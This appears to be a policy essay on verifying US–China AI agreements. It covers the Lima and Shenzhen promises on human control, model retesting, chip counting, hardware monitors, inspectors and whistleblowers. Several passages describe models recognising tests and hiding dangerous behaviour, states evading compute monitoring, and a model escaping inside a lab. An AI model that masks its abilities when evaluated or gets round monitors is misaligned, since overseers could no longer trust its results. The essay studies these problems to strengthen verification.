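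American rules on AI have already changed in this way. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If Biden had promised China that the US government would have those results, Trump would have needed a new rule to keep the promise after revoking the order.

If each American election had a 20 per cent chance of producing a president who drops an AI agreement, the agreement would have a 51 per cent chance of surviving three elections. A one-party state whose leaders had a 5 per cent chance each year of abandoning it would have a 54 per cent chance of keeping it for the same twelve years. These numbers are invented to illustrate that an occasional large risk and a small yearly one can add up to about the same total. The bigger difference for other governments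 is that they would hear about an American withdrawal the same day, while a one-party state could stay in the agreement and secretly stop complying, as the Soviet Union did with whaling.

A democratic government can cheat quietly too, but its successor may gain from exposing it, as happened in Greece.

### Lima

Biden and Xi made the first joint US–Chinese promise about AI and nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

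The promise in the Lima statement is narrow. It would let either country use AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. A president with six minutes to decide and an on-screen warning that an attack is certain would still count as being in control.

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons also required little change. American policy already required a human to make that decision, and few leaders, democratic or not, want to give a machine control of their nuclear weapons. Both countries will probably keep the promise, mainly because neither wanted to do what it rules out.

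Easy promises can still be a useful start. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be more achievable on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Older kinds of arms control have been failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

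### Shenzhen

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the two governments described their talks differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. This is much broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI. It is also weaker, because it says that Xi called for human control but not that Trump agreed, and it does not mention military decisions.

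Other accounts don't settle the matter. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no agreed safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

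The two presidents and Putin also agreed to a written declaration that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima promise and add Russia to it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

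Xi may have agreed to more in private than China wanted to publish, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement. Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to the launch of major operations. The first version could forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile automatically, while the last would allow a swarm of drones to pick its own targets once an officer had started the attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

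If a Chinese drone swarm sank a ship without anyone approving the target, the United States could accuse China of breaking a promise that China has never publicly said it made. The Lima statement was also vague, but both governments published it.

A promise is easier to check if it contains a number or a date. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports Bessent saying in September that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans but had fallen behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained that China was delivering too few rare earths. The record is mixed, but the two governments can use shipping figures to argue about it. The September fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) included a promise to hold another exchange on AI by November.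 If the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counts, they kept that promise eleven days before the deadline.

Whether the arrangement Bessent described lasts also depends on American politics. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". A later Democratic president might well keep human control over military AI, since Biden wanted something similar. But that president would hardly feel bound by what Trump had said to Xi in a meeting that produced no published text.

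### Can Beijing make its companies comply?

A one-party state can act quickly once its leaders decide to keep a promise. On 30 August 2021, Chinese regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week, and the rule took effect two days later. A similar American rule would have faced years of court challenges.

Orders don't always change what people do, though. David Zendle and colleagues studied China's earlier limit on children's gaming, from 2019, using records of about seven billion hours of play, and found no evidence that heavy gaming had declined. The records didn't separate children from adults, so the rule may have worked on some children without affecting the total, but many children were known to borrow their parents' accounts. The makers of CFC-11 are a clearer example, since they ignored a ban that their government had strong reason to enforce once the violations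 drew international attention.

Frontier AI should be easier to police than either, because China has perhaps a dozen companies that matter and the Cyberspace Administration already decides whether they can release their models to the public. If Xi promised other countries that China would require a new safety test, the agency could probably impose it within months.

The same power lets Beijing make exceptions. Officials who want DeepSeek to beat OpenAI could excuse it from a test, and no Chinese court would let a rival or a worried citizen challenge the decision. American companies can challenge a safety rule in court, which delays the government in carrying out its promises, but they have to do it in public.

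Political control also makes broken promises harder to discover. In 2023 China widened its anti-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, and police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners that a developer had skipped a promised test might now face prosecution for spying. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, though speaking up could still damage their careers.

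Outsiders in democracies sometimes notice when a company appears to break its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British legislators publicly accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the accusation seems to have done it little harm. Chinese legislators seem unlikely to write a similar public letter to Alibaba.

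## What can outsiders check without trusting the state?

If nobody in China can publicly accuse Alibaba of skipping a promised test, foreign governments need another way to find out. Two surveys set out the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checking, each of which might eventually catch a violation even if the others failed. Three use equipment built into or attached to AI chips, much of which doesn't exist yet. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and spying, which governments have used for decades. So far, though, outsiders have learned most about Chinese AI by downloading models and testing them.

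### Retesting open-weight models

Outsiders can test models from a closed political system without the state's cooperation, as long as companies keep publishing the weights. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI copied the weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers. Nobody in China had to approve the tests or even know about them. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's tests to check its setup and reproduced the company's scores. It could then test the model's hacking ability and safeguards, on which Z.ai had published nothing. CAISI's report is dated 22 days after the model's release.

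Large models are getting expensive to run, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small country could rent that many chips, and private testers can also test the models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long hacking tasks, and the British and American governments ranked the two models in the same order.

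A retest covers only the published weights. CAISI warns that the copy Z.ai runs for its customers may give different results, especially on safeguards. A retest also usually comes too late to stop a dangerous release. British and American testers did publish their results on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, but they had to use a hosted copy, and according to NIST its setup limited them to a few tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

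### What a clean retest is worth

In the earlier example, 200 of a state's 1,000 models were dangerous. If officials suppress every alarming result, a model reported as safe still has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose a foreign laboratory retests all 1,000. It knows the models less well than their developers do, so it catches only 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 120 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. Of the 840 that pass, 80 are dangerous, or about 10 per cent.

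In general, if a share *p* of models is dangerous, and the retest catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the danger after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The partners have halved the risk without believing anything the state told them. A second laboratory with the same error rates would reduce the risk to about 4 per cent, but only if it didn't tend to miss the same models as the first.

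The gain shrinks if *s* falls, which can happen in at least two ways:

| Situation | Dangerous models caught, out of 200 | Danger after a clean retest |
|---|---|---|
| The retest works as described | 120 | 10% |
| Dangerous models recognise the test 40% of the time and behave | 72 | 14% |
| They recognise it 80% of the time | 24 | 19% |
| The state publishes a safe version of half its dangerous models | 65 | 15% |
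| It publishes a safe version of all of them | 10 | 20% |

The two recognition rates are close to those Neo Research found for GLM 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. If a model recognises a test and hides what it would do, both laboratories miss the behaviour, so a second retest helps much less.

In the last two rows, the state removes the dangerous abilities before publication and keeps the original for its own use. The public is safer because the version people can download is harmless. But the retest examined only that version, so the partners can't learn from it what the state's own ministries are using.

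### If Beijing restricts its weights

Retesting would also become harder if China limited which weights its companies could publish. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 14 as prohibited exports and 26 as restricted ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the rules would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad but would not cover letting foreigners use it online.

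Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai had held back because of its hacking ability, were public by then. So the draft looks more like a licensing system than the end of Chinese open-weight models.

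Foreign testers most need to see the most dangerous models, which are also the most likely to be refused a licence. If testers could use a model only online, its developer could read their questions, guess who they were and give them a different version. The testers also couldn't switch off the safeguards that hide what a model can do. CAISI measured the hacking abilities of leading American models with some of those safeguards off, but a Chinese company would have to agree to have its models tested that way. If Beijing released only its weaker models, foreign retests would also make China appear to be falling behind, even if it wasn't.

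Still, a model that is very good at hacking probably shouldn't be available for anyone to download. Registration would also give Beijing a list of powerful models before their release. Partners need that list to notice when a test report is missing, and Beijing could share it without sharing any weights.

### How two rivals measured a bomb together

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar argument about whose measurements to believe. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify the treaty for 16 years, partly because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from how much it shakes the ground. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the ground in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger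 than an American one of the same size. The Soviet government preferred to use seismometers, but the Reagan administration wanted to bury a cable near the bomb instead. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the wave shows how powerful the explosion was.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed verification rules that used both methods and let the host block equipment from recording secrets about the weapon's design. The 1974 treaty took effect that December. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case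 of rivals making progress on arms control by working on verification together. Scientists had prepared the way for the experiment in 1986, when Cochran and Velikhov's seismic stations put Americans near the Soviet test site.

The United States and China could do something similar with two old open-weight models, one from each country. Each government would run its own tests on both models, and then the two would try to explain any differences in their results. This might show, for example, whether CAISI's private coding test favours American models. Old models contain few secrets, so neither country would risk much.

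But a model's danger is harder to measure than the size of an explosion. Two governments could agree on a model's hacking score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. Unlike a bomb, a model can also recognise that it is being tested, so success with an old model wouldn't show that the same tests work on a new one that is better at recognising them.

### Tests that both countries would accept

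A permanent set of joint tests would be riskier to share. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation and judged joint work on verification methods and written procedures less risky than work on shared infrastructure or the tests themselves. A good test of a dangerous ability includes methods for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own. Telling models to "think step by step" began as one such method, and some developers have since built it into their products. A detailed test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a score to aim for. Rivals can safely share tests for false or biased answers, but those are the least useful tests for an agreement on catastrophic risks.

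One solution, described by Scher and Thiergart, is to run the test and the model in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. This would hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The chip would also produce a digital fingerprint of the model. Inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use, so a state could no longer submit one version and use another.

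In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this fingerprint check was one to four years away. Nvidia's protection for its H100 chip then worked on only one chip at a time, far too few for a model the size of Kimi K3, and nobody had shown that it could withstand an attack by a determined government. Inspectors could instead watch the developer's staff run the tests, which needs no new technology, but they might not know whether the staff were testing the right model. Neither method prevents a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model did its best.

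Under mutual recognition, each country would test its own models and accept the other's results. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, several people told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety tests modelled on the nuclear inspection system. One session included a proposal for shared tests and mutual recognition. Mutual recognition would suit companies that don't want foreigners handling their models, but outsiders would again have to trust the state's testers.

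Spot checks would help outsiders catch false certificates. Suppose a state falsely certifies ten dangerous models a year, and its partner retests a random fifth of all certified models, detecting 60 per cent of the dangerous ones it retests, the rate used above. Each false certificate has a 12 per cent chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one in a year is 72 per cent. But a mismatch wouldn't prove that the state lied, because honest testers also miss dangerous models. Recognising another state's certificates can also spread honest mistakes. Many countries had relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

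The two countries would also have to agree on what they were certifying. An article in Just Security proposes American standards that would test for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" among other faults, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. CAICT scores models higher for agreeing with Chinese policies and values. Mutual recognition therefore seems realistic only for narrow subjects such as hacking, where laboratories in both countries can already run the same public tests.

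A shared vocabulary for incidents would be easier to agree on. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident and rules on which incidents to report and to whom. In Shanghai, Graylin heard a proposal that added a standard report form and thresholds for urgency. The proposal was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules for operating close to each other.

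That agreement worked between enemies who expected to remain enemies, but both navies could usually see a near-collision for themselves. When a model escapes inside a laboratory, only one side may see it happen. Common terms would make it harder for a government to claim that a known accident didn't count, but they wouldn't uncover a hidden one. They are still worth having because they take little effort. Graylin and colleagues report that the people they met in China were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

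### Counting chips and data centres

A government that can't inspect another state's AI model can still look for the computers that run it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that new AI chips are fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. The argument is weaker for chips that Chinese companies make at home, since foreigners would need access to the factories.

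Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners whom the figures don't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

Outsiders can use satellite images without the state's permission, and these work well for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like that of a hospital or hotel. In one trial, a program that searched for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. If a government hides its data centres, outsiders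 can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed performs about 10²⁵ calculations in a month. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The site could break the strictest limit in three days but would need about eight years to break the loosest. As training methods improve, building a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so hidden sites will matter more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and finds a related problem. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats catches up with the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the others less time to respond.

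An international register of chips, with inspectors who count a random sample, needs no new technology. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. Researchers find many data centres through building permits and company documents, so secrecy makes counting harder in China. A count inside China would also miss computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

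### Watching what the chips do

Even with a perfect count of the chips, monitors would still need to check what they are being used for. They could ask a data centre to declare every job and then check whether the jobs account for all the available chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can confirm 7 million of them, for instance by rerunning a random sample of jobs, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours aren't enough for a large training run.

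The sums are less exact in practice because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job declared as 10²⁵ calculations might take 1.5 times as many. If monitors allow for this, a cheat can hide other work within that allowance. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can run models for users but can't efficiently train a large model together. This method is cruder, but it doesn't require access to anyone's code.

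Baker and colleagues also consider devices that record the data passing between chips or the power they use. Precise monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions in all. Without much more research, a state could probably get round both these devices and the chips' own security features. Little seems to have changed by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called such technology feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

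Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust monitoring equipment from the other. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in chips it sold to China, and the company denied there were any. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, that lock the chip if they disagree. Alternatively, each bloc could build the tamper-proof case for the other's chips. Monitors would still have to check the finished products. If 1,000 devices had been doctored and monitors examined one in every thousand of all devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one doctored device.

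Like China's automated pollution monitors, this equipment would stop officials from editing the readings, which would be especially useful in a closed political system. But foreign governments can't order Beijing to accept the equipment, as Beijing could order its cities to accept the monitors.

### Inspectors and spies

Inspectors could start much sooner by counting chips, installing cameras and asking to see test logs. US regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests stationing auditors inside AI companies in the same way.

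Such inspectors see only the sites a state has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever used this power. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and the demand may reveal what its spies know. Inspectors at a frontier laboratory would also see trade secrets, so American companies would probably object as strongly as Chinese ones. In China, staff would also worry that a helpful answer might break the anti-espionage law.

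Outsiders can spy on a state without its permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own work. But China is difficult to spy on. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Some AI research also uses so little computing power that it is hard to find. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no way to find every group of computers that size.

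Intelligence is also hard for others to check. The evidence against Russia's banned missile is still mostly secret, and in 2003 the United States went to war based on faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons that didn't exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without strong intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would gain by exposing the other. That is usually true, but Soviet and Japanese whaling observers also came from rival fleets, and some didn't report the violations they saw.

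### What insiders could tell

Of these sources, only insiders and spies are likely to reveal whether a state's leaders knew that a report was false. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, both rate whistleblower programmes as useful and simple to start. Large projects are hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 25 per cent. For a carefully chosen team of 20 with the same individual chance, it would be 2 per cent.

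Closed states can prevent leaks by frightening staff and keeping teams small. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was large, was not exposed until Pasechnik revealed it seventeen years after the treaty banning such weapons was signed. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer in Hangzhou would first have to leave the country, and in 2025 some DeepSeek staff were reportedly told to hand in their passports.

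Regular private interviews with many employees would be safer, because nobody would stand out by asking for a meeting. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but in China that could mean an official is present when an engineer is asked whether the state has lied.

There will also be fewer human insiders as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A state could remove this training, but whoever removed it could also report doing so.
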